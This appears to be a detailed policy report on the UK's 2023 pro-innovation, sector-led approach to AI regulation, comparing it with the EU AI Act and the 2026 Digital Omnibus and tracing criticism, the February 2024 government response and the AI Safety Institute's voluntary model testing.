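# The UK's pro-innovation, context-based approach to AI regulation

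## The March 2023 white paper and its five principles

The UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation is a policy of governing artificial intelligence through existing regulators. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023 in the government white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper sets out proposed policy and has no legal force. The regulators for finance, medicines, data protection and other areas would each apply five shared principles to AI within their remits. The government would not create an AI regulator, and it would not legislate at first.

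British companies had told ministers that the lack of cross-cutting AI rules caused "uncertainty and inconsistency", because AI fell under a patchwork of laws that Parliament had written for other purposes. The government chose to supplement those laws with common principles that had no legal force, rather than pass a single statute covering all sectors, like the AI Act the European Union was already drafting. It hoped this would encourage growth, raise public trust in AI and strengthen the UK's position as a global leader in AI.

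### What a regulator can do

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over a sector or an area of law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical products. Others work across the whole economy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) covers discrimination. A company can answer to several regulators for the same piece of software.

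The regulators' powers differ a good deal. The ICO can fine organisations that breach data protection law, while the EHRC cannot fine those that breach equality law but can pursue damages in judicial review proceedings, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) noted.

The five principles were government guidance, which ministers addressed to regulators, not to companies. Unlike a statutory rule, which has an Act of Parliament behind it, guidance states what ministers expect, and departing from it is not in itself unlawful. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had called its 2022 draft "clear steers for regulators" that would not necessarily become mandatory obligations.

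Regulators' existing powers limit what the principles can do. In a footnote to the white paper, the UK government acknowledged that a regulator enforcing a principle beyond its powers could face a legal challenge. Another footnote describes a gap in legal services regulation. Regulators in that sector oversee only six specific activities, so an AI system that writes wills or contracts might fall outside their oversight, even though most people would call that legal work.

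### From the 2021 strategy to the white paper

The government's preference for sector regulators predates the white paper. In 2018 it agreed with the House of Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage. Ministers reopened the question in the *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021.

The UK government gave four reasons for a sector-led approach. First, many harms from AI are extensions of older harms, and the part of a system that counts as "AI" keeps changing. Second, uses vary so much that even with a general statute, someone would still have to work out the details for each use. Third, regulators had already started to respond and could move faster than a government trying to agree one regime for every sector. Fourth, AI is arriving alongside other connected changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large platforms, and a regulator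 that looks at a whole use can address them together.

Ministers acknowledged that sector regulators might contradict each other or leave gaps between their mandates. They also acknowledged that AI regulation might be limited to what data protection law covers, although the risks are much broader. The strategy therefore set out three options: remove existing burdens, keep the sector-based system as it was, or add cross-sector principles or rules. techUK (2021), the technology industry's trade body, reported that the minister Chris Philp wanted to keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum".

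The July 2022 policy paper adopted a soft form of the third option. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed six non-statutory principles and asked regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures first. It rejected a fixed central list of risks because it thought such a list would date quickly and treat similar-looking applications alike even when their risks differed. The department conceded that its approach would be less uniform than a centralised one, and offered the principles as a way to make it more consistent. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. Support for using existing regulators was strong, but many respondents wanted more central coordination, and some doubted that anyone could enforce principles without legal backing.

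The last step before the white paper was a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) counted more than ten regulators whose direct remit included digital technologies, and found that their mandates often overlapped and could conflict. He thought the UK had 12 to 24 months to become a leading place to build foundational AI companies, and he warned against regulating emerging technologies too early. The government accepted all his recommendations in *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023).

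The white paper relies on Vallance for the claim that early regulation stifles innovation. Vallance presented both this warning and the limited window for action as what he had heard from industry. Companies are better placed to judge what would slow them down than what the public would lose by waiting to regulate, and his review offers no separate evidence about the public's losses.

### Defining AI without a legal definition

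The UK government described AI by two characteristics that make it hard to regulate. Adaptivity means a system learns patterns from data, often ones people cannot easily discern, and may draw inferences its programmers did not foresee. This makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. An automated triage tool in healthcare has both characteristics. It learns from medical records and suggests causes and treatments, sometimes directly to the patient, and it may be unclear who is liable if the advice is wrong.

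The white paper gave no fixed legal definition of AI. A statute that places duties on AI systems has to define them, because a company's obligations depend on the definition. The government was proposing no such duties, so it could use a general description and let each regulator write a more detailed version for its own field. It also expected rigid definitions to go out of date. In 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had considered having no common description at all, but rejected the idea partly because the courts might then end up deciding what counted as AI, perhaps differently in each sector. Ministers accepted that they were giving up some certainty in exchange for flexibility.

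### Regulating the use

The UK government wrote that it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." It would instead regulate AI according to the likely outcome of each application. For example, an online clothing retailer might use a chatbot to sort customer service requests, and a hospital might use a similar application as part of a diagnostic process. A mistake by the retailer's chatbot would probably waste some of a customer's time, but a mistake in the hospital could harm a patient's health. Risk also varies within a sector. Even in critical infrastructure, an AI system that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly harmless.

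Regulators were also to consider the risks of not using AI, for instance that a hospital goes without a tool that would have helped its patients. The government's main argument for relying on existing regulators was that they know their fields well enough to weigh these risks against those of using AI. It thought a new cross-sector AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with their work.

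### The five principles

The principles build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The 2022 draft had six principles, which ministers reduced to five by merging safety with security.

Under the principle of *safety, security and robustness*, AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks. Every regulator, even one for which safety is normally a marginal concern, was to assess how likely AI was to endanger safety in its field. Regulators might then require companies to test their systems regularly, and could point companies to technical standards and good cybersecurity practice.

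Under the principle of *appropriate transparency and explainability*, transparency means telling the relevant people how, when and why an organisation is using AI. Explainability is the extent to which those people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Regulators were to set expectations about the information companies provide, including on training data and on who is accountable. The government called only for an "appropriate" degree of each, accepting that nobody can yet explain every AI decision in terms a person would understand. An engineer working on a self-driving car needs a more detailed account of its decisions than a passenger, who needs only enough to use it safely. After a crash, a regulator may need to know how the system operated in order to assign responsibility.

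Under *fairness*, AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The government left each regulator to decide what fairness means in its field and when it is relevant, starting from existing law such as the Equality Act 2010 and data protection legislation. Where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the regulator was to consider whether to require the organisation to justify it to that person.

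The *accountability and governance* principle calls for effective oversight and clear lines of responsibility, from the developer of a system to the business that uses it. Regulators would have to determine who is accountable under existing rules, and could ask companies for documentation, impact assessments or audits. The 2022 draft had stated that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable person or company. By 2023 the government thought it "too soon to make decisions about liability" and left liability law unchanged.

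The last principle, *contestability and redress*, is that people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. Regulators were to explain the existing routes for complaints and encourage companies to offer accessible ones of their own. This might help people find legal remedies they already had, but the UK government stated that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

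The principles can also conflict. To check whether its algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly, a company may need sensitive personal data about the people the algorithm assesses, which a regulator concerned with privacy might prefer the company not to hold. The government left such conflicts to the regulators' judgement.

### A duty held in reserve

At first, regulators would apply the principles at their own discretion, using their existing powers and resources. Industry mostly liked this, but some regulators feared they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles.

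After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that a principle required no action in its field. The duty would give a hesitant regulator a clear mandate, but it would not guarantee any particular protection for the public or place any direct obligation on AI companies.

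The UK government said it would drop even this duty if monitoring showed that the system worked without it. Ministers planned to issue the principles within six months and to encourage key regulators to publish guidance within a year. The first monitoring report, which was to consider the need for legislation, would follow. The decision on the duty therefore depended on a monitoring system that the government had yet to build. Ministers returned to the question in February 2024.

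### The central functions

Regulators working separately can miss a risk that falls between them, or give one company conflicting instructions. The 2022 paper had envisaged only a small layer of coordination. After the consultation the UK government expanded it into seven tasks, known as the central functions:

- monitoring and evaluating whether the framework works, including its effect on innovation;
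- helping regulators apply the principles consistently, and finding out where they lack the powers or skills to do so;
- assessing risks across the economy and keeping a shared register of them;
- supporting innovators, including through a regulatory sandbox;
- educating businesses and the public;
- scanning the horizon for new developments in AI;
- keeping the framework compatible with those of other countries.

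The government would carry out these tasks itself at first and later consider whether an independent body might do them better. The risk function would monitor even improbable catastrophes, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, and propose changes when a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit. Ministers also wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk", so the government would not always fill the gaps it found.

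Vallance proposed the sandbox as a live testing environment where firms could try out products under supervision, with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. He wanted one running within six months, with several regulators taking part. The UK government adopted the idea but preferred to start with a more modest version, in which experts would give firms tailored advice on navigating the rules. It pointed to the FCA's existing sandbox, which had worked with over 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster on average.

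The government's research had found gaps in AI expertise at many regulators, which were competing with private companies for a small pool of specialists. Coordination alone could not close these gaps, and the white paper suggested a shared team of experts as one possible solution.

### An insurer's pricing algorithm

The white paper uses a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, to show how the parts of its framework were supposed to work together. The company is designing an algorithm to set insurance premiums according to each client's risk. It wants its prices to be fair, partly because its brand depends on fairness, but it has delayed the launch because it cannot work out which rules apply.

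The white paper illustrates its fairness principle with a fictional company that uses an algorithm to set insurance prices. Several laws could apply. If the algorithm processes personal data, the company must do so fairly under data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office regulates. If the prices discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, the company may breach the Equality Act, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. General consumer protection law may also apply. Because the company sells insurance, it may also have to meet the requirements of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. Fairness means something slightly different in each of these regimes.

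The UK government said that under the new framework "we could expect to see" joint guidance from the ICO, the EHRC, the FCA and other relevant bodies. The guidance would set out which requirements applied to AI pricing and how the insurer could meet them, and might include template risk assessments and references to technical standards on bias. The company could then launch its product with more confidence.

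Joint guidance would be a real help to a firm that has to follow three or four sets of rules, but it would not change the rules. The ICO could still fine the company and the EHRC could not, and a customer with a suspiciously high premium would have the same legal rights as before. The plan also did not require the regulators to write the guidance, so the example depends on them finding the time and agreeing on what to say.

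### Foundation models

The insurer's algorithm has one purpose, so it is possible to list the regulators concerned. This is much harder with a foundation model, which developers train on very large amounts of data and which they or others can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. The same model might be used in a search engine, a medical device and a bank's customer service, and a defect in it could quickly spread to all of them.

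Large language models met the UK government's description of AI and so came within the framework, but the government thought they were unlikely to fall directly "within the remit of any single regulator". A regulator could deal with a medical product built on such a model, but no regulator was clearly in charge of the model itself. Some respondents to the 2022 paper had suggested placing more responsibility on the developers of foundation models, often large companies, to relieve the smaller firms that build on them. The government worried that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation, since they cannot control everything others do with their models.

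The white paper concluded that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature" and assigned them to the central monitoring and risk functions. Individual regulators could still issue guidance or requirements for language models within their own remits, for example on telling users when they are dealing with AI.

The white paper offered one firmer idea in suggesting that the government monitor the computing power developers use to train their models. Computing power is much easier to measure than data or talent, and the government said that monitoring it "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". It added that this might become less useful for tracking who has powerful models if development became more open-source. Unlike the duty to have due regard, a reporting requirement would have put a legal obligation on the developers themselves.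 The government set no threshold and made no firm proposal, but it asked in the consultation whether measuring computing power could be a useful tool for governing these models.

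## How the approach differs from the EU AI Act

The European Union chose a single horizontal law, which applies across all sectors. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, sixteen months after the UK white paper. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators had issued until then.

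Because the EU AI Act is binding law, it needs a legal definition of AI, which the white paper avoided. The Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The UK describes AI in similar terms, but in the EU a company's obligations under the Act depend on whether its product meets the definition.

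### How the Act works

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a few practices. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

Most of the Act's detailed rules concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It can also qualify because its purpose appears in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment, policing and border control. The list is quite specific, and includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. So the EU, like the UK, regulates AI mostly by what people use it for,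 but EU legislators decided in advance which uses were dangerous, while UK ministers left that to each regulator.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, a provider must manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible before sale. It must then assess whether the system complies, sign a declaration, add the CE mark found on other regulated products and, for most listed uses, register the system in an EU database. After sale, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw a system that does not comply.

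Providers carry out this assessment themselves for nearly all the listed uses, and only some biometric systems need an outside body to do it. Most high-risk systems therefore do not need a regulator's approval before sale, as medicines do, although an authority can later demand the documents.

The Act sets lighter transparency duties for systems such as chatbots and image generators. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and providers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Most other AI systems face few or no specific duties.

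General-purpose models, the EU's term for roughly what the white paper called foundation models, have their own chapter in the Act. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 2024 text presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The white paper had only raised the idea of a computing threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

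Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026). The 2024 text caps fines for breaches of most other duties at €15 million or 3%.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but much of what companies needed to comply was missing. A company that follows an official European technical standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities.

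The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and formally adopted the law in June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans;
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models, and most of the rules on penalties;
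- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and the start of fines for providers of general-purpose models;
- 2 December 2026: a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and the marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August;
- 2 December 2027: duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment;
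- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a company may keep selling new units of the same model without further certification. Public authorities and their suppliers have no such open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. Private companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, though the exemption may not last long for software that developers often redesign.

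### Five points of comparison

| | EU AI Act | UK approach of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | EU legislators, with technical detail in standards and Commission guidance | Existing regulators, guided by five non-statutory principles |
| When do they bite? | Before sale for high-risk systems, then throughout use | Whenever existing law applies, often once someone complains of harm |
| Who bears duties? | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Whoever existing law already covers, often the organisation using the AI |
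| What can a harmed person do? | Complain to an authority, ask for an explanation of certain decisions, and use existing law | Use existing complaints routes and legal claims |
| Who enforces? | National authorities, and the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | Each regulator within its remit, with unequal powers |

The contrast in timing has exceptions. UK law already requires checks on some products, including many medical devices, before they are sold. Data protection law also requires organisations to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing before they begin. But the UK has no general AI checks that a developer must complete before selling a system for a sensitive use.

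### A recruitment tool under both systems

The white paper describes a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, that uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The tool could discriminate against groups that employers have excluded in the past.

The EU AI Act lists shortlisting job candidates as a high-risk use of AI. It exempts tools that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for caseworkers at an employment agency, which it says cannot use the exemption. Even when a human recruiter makes the final decision, a tool can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

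If Good AI Recruitment built the tool itself, it would have all the provider's duties from December 2027. It would also be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the company to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell candidates that it was using the tool on them. If it noticed a risk to people's rights, it would have to suspend use and alert the authorities.

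A rejected applicant could complain to the national authority. They could also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome, a right described in *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR. Neither route provides compensation, so an applicant seeking damages would still have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The right to an explanation may be of little use before December 2027, because it depends on the tool being high-risk and the rules that classify it as high-risk do not apply until then.

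In the UK, the company would have no AI-specific list of requirements to meet. The Equality Act 2010 bars it from discriminating directly or indirectly. It must also process applicants' data fairly, tell them how it uses their data, and follow the rules for employment agencies. In its white paper, the government said it hoped that the equality and data protection regulators, the EHRC and the ICO, would write joint guidance with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate. The guidance could cover what to tell applicants, how to test for bias and how to give applicants a way to complain.

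A rejected UK applicant could ask for a copy of their data, complain to the ICO or bring a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, which can award compensation. If the tool had rejected them without meaningful human involvement, they could also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. Discrimination may be hard to prove, however, because the applicant needs facts from which a tribunal could infer it and may not even know that software ranked them below other people. The logs and explanations the EU requires would help most with this, although the discrimination claim itself would be much the same.

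To test its tool for bias, the company may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, which conflicts with privacy. The white paper left this conflict to regulators. The Act expressly permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must secure the data, share it with nobody and delete it once the bias has been corrected. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems.

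### Expertise against certainty

The best argument for the UK's design is that regulators who know a field can judge risks that a general list will miss. The Act lists pricing for life and health insurance but not motor insurance. A pricing algorithm can treat ethnic groups unfairly in any of these markets, and a financial regulator can examine them all under the same rules. It can also revise its guidance when the technology changes, without waiting for new legislation. The legal scholar Asress Gikay defended this approach in 2024 as "incrementalism", in which a country adds rules step by step as it learns about the harms. Huw Roberts and colleagues wrote in *Internet Policy Review* in 2023 that a sector-led system could produce rules suited to each context, but they worried that a government intent on promoting innovation would weaken the checks.

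The Act is less rigid than this argument implies, since the Commission can add uses to the list within the eight existing areas. But a use outside those areas would need new legislation.

The best argument for the EU's approach is that companies and the public can know in advance who must do what, and an authority can enforce it. The European Commission justifies the Act partly with a hiring example. If nobody can find out why a system rejected an applicant, it is hard to tell whether the rejection was unfair, and existing law does not solve that problem. A duty to keep records helps, and it applies even if a regulator has not had time to write guidance.

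The delay weakened the Act's claim to certainty, though. Companies had been preparing for the August 2026 deadline for almost two years when legislators formally voted in June to move it, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Mills also reports a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems would each cost €23,850 to €40,400 to bring into compliance, which would matter far more to a start-up than to a large software company. In the UK, by contrast, firms had no comparable duties and therefore no deadline, and applicants had no prospect of comparable protection. A late rule is still worth more to applicants than guidance a regulator may never write, provided the EU does not postpone the rule again.

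### Whether the gap has narrowed

In December 2026, a private company using a tool to shortlist job applicants faces similar rules in Paris and London, mainly discrimination, employment and data protection law. The difference should return at the end of 2027, because the Omnibus delayed the Act's main high-risk duties but did not remove them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

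Some changes bring the EU slightly closer to the UK. AI in machinery will now come under the EU's machinery law instead of the full high-risk chapter, and the Commission can limit the Act's duties where other product laws already offer equal protection. This approach is sectoral, but the sector's rules must match the Act's level of protection, a requirement UK regulators don't face when they apply a principle. Legislators also softened the duty to train staff in AI. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

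The Omnibus also increased regulation in some areas. It widened the AI Office's powers to supervise AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, and it added the ban on sexual deepfakes. The UK acted on the same problem through criminal law. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes new offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 of making or supplying tools for creating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. The EU ban also covers general image generators whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such use, while the UK offence on child abuse images covers only tools made or adapted to create them. The UK therefore does pass binding rules on AI, but it does so for specific harms, one at a time.

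The EU and UK still differ most on general-purpose models. The EU's duties for providers of these models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The UK has no equivalent law, although ministers promised one for the most powerful models.

### British companies and the EU market

The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A UK company that assesses candidates based in the EU may therefore fall directly under the Act, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*. If it sells a high-risk system in the EU, it must appoint a representative there.

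Good AI Recruitment could build separate versions of its tool for Britain and the EU, but maintaining two may cost more than following the EU rules in both markets. The UK's lighter approach saves more money for companies that sell only in the UK than for the exporters that ministers hoped would make the country a global leader. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that the success of the UK's policy would depend partly on decisions made elsewhere, above all in the EU, and that the country risked becoming a "reluctant follower".

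## Criticism, the February 2024 response and the regulators' record

The UK government consulted on the white paper until 21 June 2023 and published its reply on 6 February 2024. It received 409 written responses, or 359 after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Most came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions. The government cautioned that the responses might not represent public opinion, and noted that some creative industry groups had sent near-identical answers, mostly about copyright.

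Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles and that central functions would help. Over half thought the principles would cover the risks of AI if regulators implemented them effectively. But over half thought the existing routes to redress were inadequate, and a majority doubted that existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly. Half thought the approach struck the right balance between innovation and risk, and over a third disagreed.

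Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach. These companies had an interest in a policy that placed no new duties on them, but smaller firms also worried about overregulation. At the government's roundtables, some participants said new rules could entrench the market leaders, and some warned that open-source developers could not take responsibility for every use of code that anyone can download. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also backed the white paper's general approach in February 2024. It thought extensive legislation on large language models was premature, and worried that ministers had become preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety at the expense of competition and growth.

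### Principles without a legal duty

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted legislation sooner. Its interim report of August 2023, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that the government's own plan for a duty to have due regard to the principles would need an Act of Parliament. The committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech that November, the last before a general election, but the speech did not include one. The committee had warned that without one, the UK might have no law until 2025, and other countries might by then have settled on the EU's rules.

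The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, also called for a statutory duty to consider the principles. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) argued that many regulators would lack the powers to make companies comply with all five principles. The duty would not fix that, so the report also asked the government to explore a common set of powers for all regulators.

Over half of the consultation's respondents thought the duty would strengthen regulators' mandates, but others feared that rushing it would disrupt regulation and innovation. Ministers kept the principles non-statutory and "under review". They still expected to introduce the duty eventually, after looking at the regulators' plans, possible gaps in their powers and the wider case for AI legislation.

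On the same day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), which described the principles as voluntary and let regulators decide how to consider them. Regulators could rely on guidance that did not mention AI if it covered the relevant risks. DSIT planned to issue more detailed guidance by summer 2024 and to work with regulators on joint guidance only in a third phase. In the white paper, a fictional insurer and a fictional recruitment company had both relied on joint guidance to learn which rules applied to them.

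### Money and expertise

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a significant increase in regulators' funding, in line with other areas where regulators check safety. Regulators told the government much the same. Over a quarter of those who answered the relevant question wanted more technical expertise, and some said they struggled to compete with private companies for staff.

The white paper had suggested a shared team of experts, which over three quarters of respondents supported. The UK government chose a £10 million fund instead, because regulators had said they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. An equal split among the 14 bodies that ministers had asked for AI strategies would give each about £700,000. The Commons committee called the fund clearly insufficient in its final report of May 2024.

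The government was spending far more on its own expertise than on the regulators'. It committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023, and its central AI team grew from around 20 people in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that year. Most of the growth in public expertise was therefore outside the regulators, which were supposed to apply the principles.

### Gaps in coverage and redress

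Some uses of AI have no regulator with overall responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment, parts of education and policing, benefits administration and tax fraud detection by central government, and much of the private sector, including retail. General laws on data protection and equality still apply in these areas, but the institute doubted that the ICO and the EHRC could enforce them thoroughly.

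The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to analyse what this meant for individuals in three hypothetical cases. AWO assumed that the white paper's proposals were in force, along with a data protection bill then before Parliament.

| | AI that manages workers' shifts | Biometric analysis for a mortgage | Chatbot advising benefits claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
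| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

The mortgage applicant is best protected because the FCA has strong powers over lenders and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free. The worker would have to bring a civil claim or go to an employment tribunal, and might have no claim for some harms, such as generally worse working conditions. These ratings are lawyers' judgements about invented cases, so they do not measure how often people are harmed or go without redress. But they suggest that protection depended heavily on the sector a person was dealing with.

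The institute proposed piloting an AI ombudsman to take up complaints in sectors that had no such service. Participants in the government's civil society roundtables strongly supported the idea. The government did not adopt it, pointing instead to regulators' work on explaining existing routes to redress and to its own continuing analysis of liability. It promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and to publish new guidance on AI in recruitment. It also required government departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithms in decisions. These records could help a benefits claimant find out about a harmful system but would not provide compensation.

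The institute also objected to the data protection bill, which would have made it easier for organisations to take significant decisions without human involvement. The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change.

### The case for binding rules on a few developers

The white paper had called regulation of foundation models premature. The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed, because companies were already building these models into everyday products and bad practices would be harder to correct later. It wanted legislation as soon as possible and mandatory reporting by developers.

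The government moved some way towards this position in section 5.2 of its February 2024 response, on "highly capable general-purpose AI". The term covers foundation models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. For the large majority of AI systems, ministers still thought it best to regulate how they are used, but they gave several reasons why this might not be enough for the most capable models.

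The white paper had already noted that no single regulator was in charge of such models. Existing law also tends to place responsibility on the organisation using a system, which may have no means of finding or correcting a fault that arose in training. The developer could do more about it, but many regulators struggle to enforce their rules against developers. The ICO is one exception, as it can act against a developer that breaches data protection law.

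In an example from the UK government, a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from another British company. The tool runs on a foreign foundation model trained on biased employment data. When a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm is likely to be liable, although it neither built the tool nor trained the model. Equality law would apply to the tool's maker only in limited circumstances, and the model's developer would be even harder to hold liable. The government thought this could leave harms uncorrected and discourage firms from adopting AI, so the example also supports the view that regulating developers can be good for innovation.

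The proposed rules would cover only the few companies building the most capable models. These companies might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards or act against misuse and unfair bias. To decide which models were covered, the government suggested combining the computing power used in training with tests of capabilities in risky areas, and updating the thresholds as the technology changed. Half of respondents thought computing power was an inadequate basis for regulation. Ministers agreed it was imperfect, but noted that some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do.

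They did not propose a bill. The government would consider legislating only if it concluded that:

- existing measures were no longer adequate;
- it had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

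These conditions are sensible but demanding and vague. The government set no date for assessing them and did not say what evidence would satisfy them. It promised only to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". In May 2024, the Commons committee tried to make the test firmer by recommending that the next government report to Parliament every quarter on whether the conditions had been met, and be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing law proved insufficient.

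### Voluntary testing by AISI

Until then, the government would rely on developers to cooperate. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, seven companies published their safety policies at the government's request. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The foundation model taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that would carry out this testing for the UK.

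AISI's tasks were to test advanced models, research AI safety and share information with governments, companies and researchers. The UK government stressed that AISI was "not a regulator" and would not certify models as safe, because the available tests could not show that a model was safe. If AISI found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's risk and regulatory teams. It had no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

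This arrangement gave ministers technical knowledge that no existing regulator had, and did so much sooner than a new law could have. But some of the evidence on whether voluntary measures were working depended on the developers' cooperation. In May 2024 the Commons committee was concerned by reports that AISI had not been able to test some models before release, and it wanted the government to name any developer that refused. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It still depended on the companies' agreement, whereas the EU set binding duties for general-purpose models.

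### The central functions and the missing duty

The central functions were slow to start. The Lords committee found that at the end of November 2023, eight months after the white paper, regulators still did not know the status of the central support function or how it would work. The committee considered this a serious failing because the whole approach depended on that support.

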